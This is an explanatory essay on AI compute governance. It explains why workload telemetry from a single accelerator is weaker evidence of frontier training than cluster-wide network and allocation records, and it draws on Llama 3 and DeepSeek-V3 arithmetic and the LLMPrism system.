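# Why telemetry from one AI chip is weaker evidence of training than telemetry from a whole cluster

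## Training, inference and what hardware measurements record

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, processors built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A working accelerator draws power, heats up, fills its memory and exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Telemetry records this activity but not the code or data the chip is processing. Workload classification means using telemetry to decide what kind of job the hardware is running. The operator is the party that runs the hardware, and the verifier is the party that wants to classify its workload. The verifier could be a regulator, an inspector under a treaty or a cloud company checking on its customers.

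In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) state the verifier's question as "Is a monitored GPU being used for training?" This could mean either whether the chip is computing weight updates (changes to the numbers that make up a model) or whether it belongs to a training run large enough to fall under a rule. A rented GPU that a student uses to fine-tune a small model (train it a little further on new data) is computing weight updates, and so is a GPU in a run on sixteen thousand chips, so "yes, it's training" would be correct for both.

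*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the whole approach, makes a similar distinction. It uses "workload classification" for finding a workload's class and "compute accounting" for finding how many operations it involves. A verifier concerned with large runs needs both, and also needs to know which chips are working on the same job.

Classifying workloads matters because several rules, real and proposed, treat training differently from inference, which is running a finished model to get outputs. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. An international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would monitor training above set thresholds, and restrict or prohibit it, while allowing inference. Enforcing such an agreement would require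 telling the two apart on someone else's hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that parties who suspect their rivals of breaking the rules may race ahead themselves, and that verifiable assurances help counter this. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules as fine-tuning grows more powerful and as developers get more capability out of extra computation at inference time.

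### One training step and what it costs

A language model's weights, or parameters, are stored in large matrices, and training adjusts them in steps. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and compare its predictions with the text that came next. In the backward pass, they work back from the error, layer by layer, to compute how each weight should change. The optimizer update then changes the weights, once per step. Inference uses only forward passes.

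The costs follow from matrix multiplication. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters costs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass costs double. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of an online textbook, shows why with a single layer C = AB, where A holds the layer's inputs, B its weights, and L is the error:

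- gradient for the weights: ∂L/∂B = Aᵀ(∂L/∂C)
- gradient for the inputs: ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ

The optimizer uses the weight gradient to update the layer's weights, and backpropagation uses the input gradient to calculate the gradients for the layer before it. Computing each gradient takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4N operations per token. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, compared with 2N for inference. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this rule of thumb.

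This is only a rule of thumb. It ignores most of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on one another, and that computation dominates for very long texts (beyond roughly 64,000 tokens for a model about 8,000 units wide). In mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, N must count only the parameters that a token activates. Memory limits can also raise the training figure. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that a 64-layer model about 8,000 units wide, with 4 million tokens in a batch, would have to save 84 terabytes of them to avoid all recomputation. Developers often discard most of these results and compute them again. According to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), this adds another forward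 pass, which brings training to about 8N per token.

A verifier can't identify training by looking for this factor of three or four in a chip's power draw, because the factor applies per token and telemetry doesn't include a token count. A chip that serves 3,000 tokens a second does about as much arithmetic as one that trains the same model on 1,000 tokens a second. The ratio still limits cheating. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training requires energy for the backward pass, whatever the software makes the job look like.

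The optimizer update, which inference lacks, is more distinctive. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 GPU and found that the update distinguished training more than anything else did. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth to limit the update's speed, since the chip is mostly moving numbers and doing little arithmetic on them, so the update draws less current than the forward and backward passes before it.

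### Prefill and decode

A chip's telemetry during inference can look quite different from moment to moment because language models answer in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, using that cache for each new token.

Processing a prompt and decoding differ in how often the chip reuses each weight after fetching it from memory. With a 1,000-token prompt, it uses each fetched weight 1,000 times. When it decodes for a single user, it uses each fetched weight only once, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* estimates that, on one type of TPU, the main matrix multiplications need a batch of about 240 tokens before arithmetic speed limits them instead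 of memory bandwidth. Operators can approach that batch size in decoding by serving many users together, but each user has a separate cache, so memory bandwidth still limits attention at any batch size.

Training reuses each weight over a very large batch, so in this respect it resembles prefill much more than decode. Based on the arithmetic alone, a server that mostly reads long documents and returns short answers is therefore harder for a classifier to distinguish from training than one that writes long answers to short questions. The balance between prefill and decode can also change on the same machine. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that, on a single GPU with answers fixed at 128 tokens, longer inputs moved most of the waiting time from decode to prefill.

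Power draw can differ between prefill and decode, but it is a poor measure of how many operations a chip performs. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as a short burst of high power and decode as a long stretch at lower power. *HAWK* (2026) found that decode used the chip's matrix-multiplication units poorly (35% utilization in one of the main operations, 22% in attention), yet the power draw of the whole board did not closely follow the difference in efficiency between the phases. These findings are compatible because moving data also takes energy, so decode can draw less power than prefill and still draw much more than its arithmetic would suggest.

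### Splitting a model over many chips

Large models don't fit on one accelerator, and even fairly small ones barely fit during training. For a model with 13 billion parameters, How To Scale Your Model estimates that training takes 40 gigabytes for the weights and another 100 for the optimizer state. Together these would nearly fill an H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, and leave almost no room for intermediate results. Inference with the same model needs about 26 gigabytes for the weights, plus the KV cache.

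Developers have several ways of dividing the work, and Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *RAPID-LLM*, set out the communication that each one causes.

In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. In each training step, the groups average their gradients through an all-reduce, a collective operation that combines numbers from every participant and returns the result to all of them.

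Tensor parallelism splits the weights of individual layers across chips. The chips have to combine their partial results in both the forward and backward passes.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into consecutive stages and puts each stage on a different chip or group of chips. Small batches of data move directly between neighbouring stages.

Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across different chips. An all-to-all exchange sends each token's data to the chips that hold its experts and returns the results.

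Real training runs combine these methods. The last stage of pre-training for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 16,384 GPUs, with 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 8-way data parallelism, and a 16-way split of each long text across chips. Inference on a large model uses many of the same arrangements, and Karfakis and colleagues note that its communication is largely that of the forward pass. Data parallelism is the exception, because its traffic comes entirely from averaging gradients in the backward pass, which copies of a model that only answer users don't do.

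### What can be measured, and at which level

Chip readings are the most local kind of telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari use nine counters that Nvidia GPUs provide with no overhead for the running job, and read them once a second: processor utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over the link to the host computer. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped an external probe around the power supply cables of their H200 and took ten million samples a second, but measured only the current.

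A node is one server, usually with several accelerators. At this level, a verifier can also measure the traffic between those accelerators and the power used by the rest of the server. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a tool for measuring the energy use of inference, records power separately for GPUs, CPUs and memory, and takes the full node's power from the server's management sensors or the rack's power unit.

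Network measurements record how much data moves between nodes, which nodes send and receive it, and when. A cluster, which is many nodes joined by a fast network, also has allocation records. These show how many chips a customer has, how a network connects them, and how long the customer keeps them.

Heim and colleagues similarly sorted the data that cloud companies hold, using provider documents and six interviews with providers in 2023 and 2024.

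| Category | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing-related technical data | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level data | Power consumption, bandwidth between nodes | Yes | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node-level data | Accelerator and memory-bandwidth utilization | Some do | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
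| Workload-level data | Code, training data, settings | No | Unclear |

Billing data are the hardest records in this table for a customer to falsify, provided there is an independent cloud company between the customer and the verifier. When the AI developer owns the data centre, it also controls the records. Chip readings have a similar weakness. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, observes that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust.

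Heim and colleagues also listed four features they expected to distinguish frontier-scale training in 2024: tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant utilization over time, characteristic patterns of communication within and between nodes, and little traffic to outside networks. Nobody had tested these expectations on frontier runs. Of the four features, a verifier could hope to measure only constant utilization on one chip.

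### What "weaker evidence" means

"Weaker evidence" here means evidence with a likelihood ratio closer to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the chip is training divided by its probability if the chip is not training. At a ratio of 1, the observation is equally likely either way, so it doesn't help determine whether the chip is training. Ratios further above 1 support training more strongly, and ratios below 1 count against it.

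Rahman and Tajdari's baseline classifier flagged 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 32. That is strong evidence of training, but how confident a verifier should be also depends on how common training is. If 10 chips out of 1,000 are training, the classifier will flag all or nearly all of those 10, along with about 30 of the other 990. The chance that a flagged chip is training is then roughly one in four.

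The ratio also depends on which possibilities are being compared. Suppose the classifier flags 98.9% of chips in both huge runs and small fine-tuning jobs. The flag then has a ratio of exactly 1 as evidence for a huge run over a small job. If the comparison is instead between chips in huge runs and all other chips, and we assume for illustration that 30% of those others are busy with small training jobs, the classifier would flag about 32% of the others. The ratio for "this chip belongs to a huge run" would be about 3. The evidence is about ten times weaker than before, even though the chip, reading and classifier are the same. A verifier who wants a higher ratio has to find observations that differ between huge and small runs, such as thousands of chips that one customer holds for months, or a gradient exchange that includes all of them.

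## What one chip does in a training run that is split over thousands

In a large training run, each chip holds a small part of the model and spends most of its time multiplying matrices. A chip that processes users' documents or runs an engineering simulation may also spend most of its time multiplying matrices. How well one chip's readings can be used to distinguish training from other work therefore depends on how similar the multiplications are and on what the chip does between them.

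### Operations per byte

A chip's power draw and utilization depend heavily on whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits its speed. To determine which, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* compares the number of operations a job performs per byte moved to or from memory with the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Jobs above this ratio are compute-bound, and those below it are memory-bound.

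In this example, a layer's weights form a d-by-d matrix, and a batch has T tokens, each a row of d numbers. Each number takes two bytes in 16-bit format.

- operations: 2Td²
- bytes: 2Td for the inputs, 2d² for the weights and 2Td for the outputs
- operations per byte: 2Td² / (4Td + 2d²) = Td / (2T + d)

For a layer with d = 8,192, this gives:

| Job | Tokens in the batch (T) | Operations per byte | What limits an H100 |
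|---|---|---|---|
| Training, forward pass | 8,192 | about 2,731 | Arithmetic |
| Prefill | 8,192 | about 2,731 | Arithmetic |
| Decode for 64 users | 64 | about 63 | Memory bandwidth |
| Decode for one user | 1 | about 1 | Memory bandwidth |

The formula gives the same figure for training and prefill because it depends only on T and d. An H100 becomes compute-bound on this layer at about 318 tokens, and both jobs process far more than that.

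The compute-bound point varies from chip to chip, so a verifier also has to know which chip is running. Modal, a cloud company, lists 156 operations per byte for the older A100. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) finds that the point is eight times lower on the H20, another Nvidia chip, than on the H100. With 8-bit numbers, a decode batch of 64 tokens on the layer above performs about 126 operations per byte. It is therefore memory-bound on an H100, where the compute-bound point at 8 bits is about 590, and compute-bound on an H20, where it is about 74.

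### The backward pass

On this layer, the two gradient multiplications in the backward pass take 2Td² operations each, the same as the one in the forward pass. All three involve two T-by-d arrays and one d-by-d array, so they have the same number of operations per byte. The chip writes the d-by-d array when it computes the weight gradient and reads it in the other two multiplications. Developers often add up weight gradients in 32-bit numbers for accuracy, as Meta did for Llama 3. The chip then has to read the running total and write it back, which lowers that multiplication from 2,731 operations per byte to about 1,365. That is still more than four times what an H100 needs to be compute-bound.

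A chip can therefore go from forward to backward pass without much change in how hard its arithmetic units work. But when Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one GPU's current, they found that the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update differed, most clearly at frequencies below 200 hertz. A meter needs hundreds of readings a second to follow changes that fast, so one reading a second is far too slow.

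The amount of arithmetic in the optimizer update depends on the number of weights, not on how many tokens the chip has processed. Epoch AI estimates that, with small batches, the update raises the number of operations after the forward pass from about two to about three times the number in the forward pass. Large training runs use very large batches, so the update adds little arithmetic.

### A pipeline stage

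For the main part of Llama 3 405B's pre-training, Meta divided the model's 126 layers among 16 pipeline positions, so most chips worked on eight layers. Within each position, eight chips in one server split each layer through tensor parallelism. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the project, gives the largest weight matrices in a layer as 16,384 by 53,248, so each of the eight chips holds a 16,384-by-6,656 piece. With one 8,192-token text at a time, multiplying by that piece takes about 3,000 operations per byte.

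Meta also split the finished model for inference, because in 16-bit format it doesn't fit on one server with eight H100s. Meta ran it on two servers, with tensor parallelism inside each and a pipeline between them. A chip in this setup does large multiplications during prefill, exchanges partial results with the seven other chips in its server, and passes data to the next stage, as a chip does during a forward pass in training.

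However, a pipeline stage in training also runs backward passes, computes the gradients for its own layers, and updates their weights. Data also travels both ways between stages, with results going forward and gradients coming back.

Training also leaves gaps in a chip's work, called "bubbles". The pipeline has to empty before the weights change, so some chips have no work at the start or end of each step. Meta's paper gives the ratio of this idle time to useful computing time as (P − 1) / (V × M), where P is the number of pipeline positions, V the number of separate groups of layers on each chip, and M the number of small batches in a step. With P = 16, V = 8 and M = 16, the ratio is about 12%. These values fit Meta's description if each group is one layer and each small batch is one text. Inference has no backward pass, so it doesn't need to empty the pipeline. An inference chip may still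 be idle when few requests arrive, but those gaps don't recur at every step.

Whether a verifier could mistake a training stage for inference therefore depends on how often the monitor takes readings, how long it runs, and which signals it reads. Average power over a minute could be similar in both jobs, but a recording with frequent readings over several whole training steps contains backward passes, bubbles and updates.

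### An expert shard

In a mixture-of-experts model, a chip that holds a few experts works only on the tokens that the model routes to them. If the routing is even:

tokens per expert = tokens × experts chosen per token / experts in total

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 256 such experts in most of its layers and chooses eight for each token, so each expert gets one thirty-second of the tokens on average. *Think Before You Grid-Search* analyses a similar model decoding with a batch of 64, which leaves each expert an average of two tokens. With so few tokens per expert, decode performs only about 11 operations per byte. Prefill performs around 1,000, enough to be compute-bound on both an H20 and an H100.

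Operators avoid such small batches by pooling tokens from many chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek spread its experts over 32 GPUs for prefill so that each expert would get a large enough batch. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek's decode setup, which used 144 GPUs with two experts on each. For training, *Memory*, an online analysis of how DeepSeek-V3 fits on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, covers a 64-way split and texts of 4,096 tokens. The table applies the formula to these arrangements, using illustrative numbers of tokens per chip for prefill and decode.

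| Job | Chips sharing the experts | Tokens from each chip | Tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 64 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Prefill | 32 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Decode | 144 | 64 | 288 |

Training and prefill are both compute-bound here, and pooling brings even decode close to being compute-bound. DeepSeek keeps extra copies of its busiest experts, which would lower the inference figures a little.

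Training and inference also both need the same all-to-all exchange of tokens, but training repeats it in the backward pass and the chip has to update its experts' weights. Routing is rarely perfectly even, so a chip whose experts receive few tokens may be memory-bound during training while its neighbours are compute-bound. One chip can therefore be a poor sample of the whole job.

### A large-batch forward pass

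Some jobs run forward passes over huge amounts of text but generate little or no text. For example, while preparing Llama 3, Meta trained a small Llama model to sort fine-tuning data by topic, ran it over all the data, and used other models to score quality. Prefill servers for long documents do similar work, as do some chips that process samples for reinforcement learning.

For these jobs, attention also matches training's forward pass. How To Scale Your Model estimates that attention takes about TG / (G + 1) operations per byte when a model reads T tokens together, where G is the number of query heads (parallel parts of the attention mechanism) that share one set of cached data. In Llama 3 405B, G is 16, so a text of 8,192 tokens gives about 7,700 operations per byte in both training and prefill. In decode, the figure can't rise above 16, however long the text is.

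A forward-only job has no backward pass or weight update, so the chip can discard most intermediate results once it has used them. But a steady forward-only job lacks the slow, memory-bound decoding that makes most chatbot servers easy to tell apart from training.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested this difficult comparison using inference recordings that contained only prefill-style forward passes, with the same batch size as in training and no decoding. Their classifier still separated most of these recordings from training, but each training recording included at least one complete optimizer update for a model that ran on a single chip. The update may be much shorter on a chip in a much larger run.

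### Dense linear algebra in science

Engineers and scientists also multiply large matrices, for instance to solve large systems of equations. They commonly use 64-bit numbers. At that precision, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n/12 operations per byte, or about 683 when n is 8,192. That is easily compute-bound on an H100, which performs 64-bit arithmetic more slowly than 16-bit arithmetic. A verifier who reads only average power and utilization could confuse such a job with training. The numerical format may affect the power trace, though, and many solvers work on a shrinking part of the matrix, so their activity changes as they run. Some scientific computing is easier to tell from training, such as the fast Fourier transforms and simulations of many interacting bodies that Rahman and Tajdari included, because neither usually relies on large matrix multiplications. Gargiulo and Kulp's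 non-AI recordings included plain 16-bit matrix multiplication, which is closer to training but lacks a solver's changing workload.

### One chip in the Llama 3 run

Meta's 2024 run shows how long each kind of work lasts on one chip. Newer runs use other chips and layouts, but Meta documented this one in unusual detail. The main stage used 16,384 H100s with 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism. Meta switched to the 8-way data parallelism described above when it later trained on longer texts. Meta didn't publish the timings below, which are estimated from the main stage's configuration and reported speed of 400 trillion operations a second per GPU.

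- weights per chip: 405 billion / (8 × 16) ≈ 3.2 billion
- tokens per step: 128 × 16 texts × 8,192 tokens ≈ 16.8 million
- operations per step: 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million ≈ 4.1 × 10^19
- operations per second, all chips: 16,384 × 400 trillion ≈ 6.6 × 10^18
- time per step: about 6.2 seconds

Counting attention in full would add roughly 6% at this text length.

Within a step, the chip switches between short pieces of forward and backward work. For one text and one layer, its share of the forward pass takes about 16 milliseconds and its share of the backward pass about 32. If a monitor reads a counter once a second, the chip can complete around twenty such pairs between readings.

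The update is harder to estimate. Meta used AdamW, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for each weight. If the gradient, both averages and a precise copy of the weight are all 32-bit numbers, the chip reads four numbers and writes three, which comes to 28 bytes per weight. Updating all 3.2 billion weights at full memory bandwidth would then take:

3.2 billion × 28 bytes / 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 26 milliseconds

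The figure of 28 bytes is an assumption. DeepSeek used 16-bit averages for its V3 model. With 16-bit averages, the same update would move 20 bytes per weight and take about 19 milliseconds.

In Meta's run, however, each chip updated only a fraction of the weights it held. Data parallelism gave 128 chips the same 3.2 billion weights, and repeating the same update on all of them would have wasted time and memory. Meta sharded the optimizer state, so each chip kept a different 1/128 of it and updated only the corresponding weights. That is about 25 million weights per chip, which would take about 0.2 milliseconds to update.

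With full sharding, the time for an update depends only on the size of the model, the number of chips and their memory bandwidth:

update time ≈ total weights × bytes per weight / (number of chips × memory bandwidth)

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, on 2,048 GPUs. At 20 bytes per weight and the H100's bandwidth, its update would take about 2 milliseconds, ten times as long as Llama's. For a given model, adding chips shortens the update on each one. In Gargiulo and Kulp's full fine-tuning recordings, one GPU updated a whole model of 4 to 21 billion weights, about 160 to 850 times as many as one chip did in Meta's run. The feature that best distinguished training in their experiment would therefore be much briefer in a large, fully sharded run.

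Whether a monitor detects the update therefore depends heavily on how often it samples and how long it records. A counter that took an instantaneous reading once a second would catch a 26-millisecond update about once every four minutes, and a 0.2-millisecond update about once every eight hours. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would record about 2,000 samples during the shorter update. But their recordings lasted five seconds, less than one Llama step, so about one in five recordings of that length would contain no update. Some of their classifier's measures also averaged the current over 2 milliseconds, which would make a 0.2-millisecond dip look shallower. A verifier could use longer recordings and finer measures, but would then need to test the classifier again on chips from a sharded run.

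Chips combine their gradients before each weight update and collect the new weights afterwards, and this communication can cause its own dip in power draw. At the 400 gigabits a second of Meta's network links, moving one chip's full set of 32-bit gradients would take about 0.25 seconds, and moving the new 16-bit weights another 0.13. Meta overlapped such transfers with computation, so the actual pause could be much shorter. Still, Meta reported that power demand could swing by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs waited for communication or for the job to save its progress. Spread over tens of thousands of GPUs, that is several hundred watts each.

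A slow counter might record such a pause, or the pipeline bubble, even if it misses the update. One reading per second gives about six per step, so a 30-second window could show a rhythm that repeats nearly five times. The rhythm alone wouldn't prove training, because inference on batches of equal size can also repeat regularly, and a scientific simulation may pause whenever its chips exchange results.

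### Memory use

Training a model on a single chip often takes more memory than inference because the chip must also hold gradients and optimizer state, but sharding across many chips removes most of the difference. The next estimates use the same assumptions about Llama 3 405B as the 28-byte update.

| Stored on one training chip | Bytes per weight | Without sharding | With 128-way sharding of gradients and optimizer state |
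|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 6.3 GB | 6.3 GB |
| 32-bit gradients | 4 | 12.7 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Optimizer state, including precise weights | 12 | 38.0 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Total | 18 | 57 GB | 6.7 GB |

The weights stay at 6.3 gigabytes because Meta kept each chip's full 16-bit share in memory between the forward and backward passes. Gradients may temporarily take more space than the table shows while a chip is computing them. Once the chips have divided up the gradients, the training-specific data on each chip drops from about 51 gigabytes to 0.4. A chip training a separate 3.2-billion-weight model on its own, with the same number formats, has to keep all 51 gigabytes. By this measure, the chip running the small job looks more like it is training than a chip in the 16,384-chip run does.

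Intermediate results from forward passes take up much of the rest of a training chip's memory. Meta had enough room to keep these results for texts of 8,192 tokens without routinely discarding and recomputing them. The first stage of the pipeline also needs more memory than later ones.

*Memory* describes a tighter case, training DeepSeek-V3, which needs more than 100 times the memory of one H100 before any splitting. Pipeline and expert parallelism divide the weights and gradients, sharding divides the optimizer state further, and recomputation and 8-bit formats reduce the memory that intermediate results take up. Together, these methods fit the job on 2,048 H100s and leave about 18 of each chip's 80 gigabytes free.

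An inference chip's memory can be just as full as a training chip's. In Meta's arrangement with 16 GPUs, each GPU holds about 51 gigabytes of Llama's weights, eight times as much as a training chip holds, which leaves about 29 gigabytes for the KV cache. Each token takes up about 32 kilobytes of cache on each GPU, so a busy service can fill that space with roughly 900,000 tokens, or 110 conversations of 8,192 tokens each.

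Memory use over time could be more informative than the total, because intermediate results build up and disappear in a regular order during training, whereas the cache used in inference grows and shrinks as users come and go. But software for both jobs commonly reserves large blocks of memory and keeps them, so a counter that reports only how much memory is in use may show a nearly constant, nearly full chip in either case.

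## What can be seen only when many devices are observed together

A chip in Meta's Llama 3 run worked with thousands of others, but the counters discussed so far record only how busy one chip is and how much data it moves. A verifier who compares records from many devices can also find out three things that one chip's record shows only in part: which chips exchange data, whether their steps follow the same rhythm, and whether the same group stays together for weeks.

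### The communication graph

A communication graph has a point for every chip and a line between any two chips that exchange data. One chip's network traffic shows, at best, the lines that end at that chip. It doesn't show whether the chips at the other ends of those lines also exchange data with each other, or how far the group extends beyond them.

Telemetry from one chip can show a very small part of the cluster. In a ring all-reduce, a common way to average gradients, each chip sends data only to the next chip in the ring and receives it only from the one before. A chip therefore has two partners whether the ring contains three chips or 128. To count the chips, a verifier has to trace the whole ring, using records from the other chips or from the network switches between them.

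Ordinary chip telemetry doesn't identify even those two partners. The nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari used include the amount of traffic between the GPU and its host computer, but not where the data went next. Byte totals from switches have a similar weakness, because each counter adds up all the traffic that passes through it. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports that the totals couldn't be attributed to individual jobs on a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 GPUs. During measurements of a job on 32 servers, another job on six servers inflated the figures. A verifier who wants the graph needs flow records, which list separate transfers with their source and destination.

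### Rebuilding a training job from network traffic

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of a job's structure engineers can infer from flow records. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built LLMPrism to diagnose slow training jobs on a platform where customers rent GPUs. The platform's engineers know which machines each customer has rented, but not how many jobs the customer is running, which machines belong to each job, or how the customer has divided the model.

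The platform's switches copy parts of the packets they carry to a storage server. LLMPrism uses the resulting flow records, which give each transfer's start time, duration, size, source and destination, and the switches it crossed. It doesn't need the customer's code, and customers don't have to install anything.

LLMPrism takes about a minute of flow records and puts any two GPUs connected by a chain of transfers in the same group. This works only if the minute includes the job's important exchanges, as it easily would in a run like Llama 3's, with roughly ten steps a minute. The method also assumes that GPUs in different jobs never exchange data, since a single transfer between two jobs would merge their groups.

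The groups are still incomplete because traffic inside a server never reaches the network switches. In the Llama 3 run, for example, the eight GPUs in each server exchanged partial results over its internal links. If each GPU otherwise exchanged data only with GPUs in the same position in other servers, which is a typical arrangement, the flow records would show eight separate groups of 2,048 GPUs. LLMPrism uses the platform's map of which GPUs are in which server to merge groups that cover exactly the same servers. All eight groups would cover the same 2,048 servers, so merging them would give one job of 16,384 GPUs.

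This rule can also go wrong. If two jobs shared the same servers, with each job using four GPUs per server, they would look like one job. And a training job that fits inside a single server sends no gradient traffic through the switches, so a verifier would have to rely on readings from the chips or the server.

LLMPrism next works out where each training step ends. For every pair of GPUs that exchange data, it measures the gaps between successive transfers, which are much shorter within a step than between steps. A method called Bayesian online change-point detection then estimates, after each transfer, the probability that the pattern has just changed. It does this with a run length, r, that counts the transfers since the last change:

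- if the pattern changes at transfer t: r(t) = 0
- otherwise: r(t) = r(t − 1) + 1

The system marks a step boundary when the probability that r(t) is zero exceeds 0.95.

Once LLMPrism has separated the steps, it can use transfer sizes to distinguish pipeline links from data-parallel links. Neighbouring pipeline stages pass on the results for one small batch at a time, so their transfers are all the same size. A gradient exchange is a large collective operation that usually breaks up into transfers of several sizes. For each link, LLMPrism counts the different sizes in each step and takes the most common count over all steps, so that a few lost or incomplete records don't affect the label. If that count is one, it labels the link as pipeline, and otherwise as data parallel.

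Some data-parallel links are still mislabeled, and LLMPrism uses the rest of the graph to correct them. If chip A averages gradients with chip B, and B does so with chip C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group. The system therefore finds every set of chips connected by data-parallel links and changes any pipeline label within the set to data-parallel.

Results with and without this correction show how much judging the links together improves on judging each one separately. With one minute of records, the system labelled 96.00% of links correctly before the correction and 100% after it. With ten minutes of records and no correction, it reached 99.61%, so in this case judging the links together improved accuracy more than recording for ten times as long.

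Finally, LLMPrism estimates a timeline of what each GPU was doing, using only traffic outside the chip. It treats the end of each burst of data-parallel traffic as the end of a step, puts the pipeline and data-parallel transfers in order, and counts the gaps between them as computing time.

### How far the LLMPrism results go

Jiang and colleagues tested each part of the system separately.

| Task | Test | Result |
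|---|---|---|
| Finding the jobs | One minute of records from 2,880 GPUs | All 19 training jobs found |
| Labelling the links | Five jobs, each on 1,024 GPUs | 100% of links correct with one minute of records |
| Rebuilding timelines | One job on 1,024 GPUs | Error within 0.3% |

They checked the list of jobs by hand with the customers who ran them, and compared the timelines with logs and the output of a software profiler. The platform, which serves hundreds of internal users and partner organisations, has used LLMPrism since October 2024.

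The perfect scores come from small samples. If the 19 jobs were independent, finding all of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is at least about 85%. The five jobs in the labelling test contained many links, but links within a job share a layout, so the test covered at most five layouts.

Every job in these tests was a training job, which is a more serious limit for a verifier. Jiang and colleagues built LLMPrism for customers who wanted their training to run faster and had no reason to disguise it. They didn't measure how often it would mistake a chatbot service or a scientific simulation for training. Its first step would group the chips in those jobs too, since it groups any chips that exchange data.

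The labels don't solve this problem either, because LLMPrism has only two. If a service sent cached data between servers for prompts of many lengths, the transfers would come in many sizes, and LLMPrism's rule would probably label them as data parallel. Traffic between experts in a mixture-of-experts model has no label of its own.

The results therefore show that a verifier with access to the switches can recover how a cooperative training job is organised. Distinguishing training from serving would require a further test on both kinds of work. That test could look for gradient exchanges, which serving doesn't need.

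### How much data a gradient exchange moves

The size of a gradient exchange follows from how a ring all-reduce works. Each of the D chips in the ring divides its gradients into D equal pieces. In every round, it passes a piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers. After D − 1 rounds, each chip holds one finished piece, and the chips need another D − 1 rounds to pass the finished pieces around. Every chip therefore sends 2(D − 1) pieces:

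bytes sent per chip per step = 2 × (D − 1) / D × bytes of gradients

In the main stage of the Llama 3 run, each chip held about 3.16 billion weights. At two bytes each, the gradients for those weights take up 6.3 gigabytes, and with 128 chips in the ring, each chip would send about 12.6 gigabytes per step. The actual figure was probably higher because Meta added up gradients in 32-bit numbers. Sending those and then collecting the new 16-bit weights would come to about 18.8 gigabytes.

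The next table keeps the two-byte gradients and the same number of weights per chip, and changes only the number of chips in the ring.

| Chips in the ring | Sent by each chip per step | Sent by the whole ring per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 GB | 13 GB |
| 8 | 11.1 GB | 89 GB |
| 128 | 12.6 GB | 1,607 GB |
| 1,024 | 12.6 GB | 12,947 GB |

A ring of 1,024 chips moves about 146 times as much data as a ring of eight, but each chip in it sends only 14% more. Between 128 and 1,024 chips, the difference per chip is less than 1%. A verifier who measured one chip's traffic perfectly would still learn almost nothing about the size of a large run. To find the total, the verifier has to add up the traffic of all the chips in the ring.

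Gradient traffic is much larger than the text traffic of a chatbot service. A chip that sends 12.6 gigabytes in each 6.2-second step averages about 2 gigabytes a second. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) reports a throughput of about 75,500 tokens a second for one language-model serving system. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so that is about 0.3 megabytes a second. Even at 100 bytes per token, to allow for formatting and network overhead, the whole system would exchange about 7.6 megabytes a second with its users, and a single chip in the training run would send more than 250 times as much.

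A verifier who finds gigabytes a second flowing between servers can rule out users' text as the explanation. The traffic could still come from inference, because a service that spreads one model over many servers also moves a lot of data between them. To tell training from inference, the verifier would have to check the kind of exchange as well as its size.

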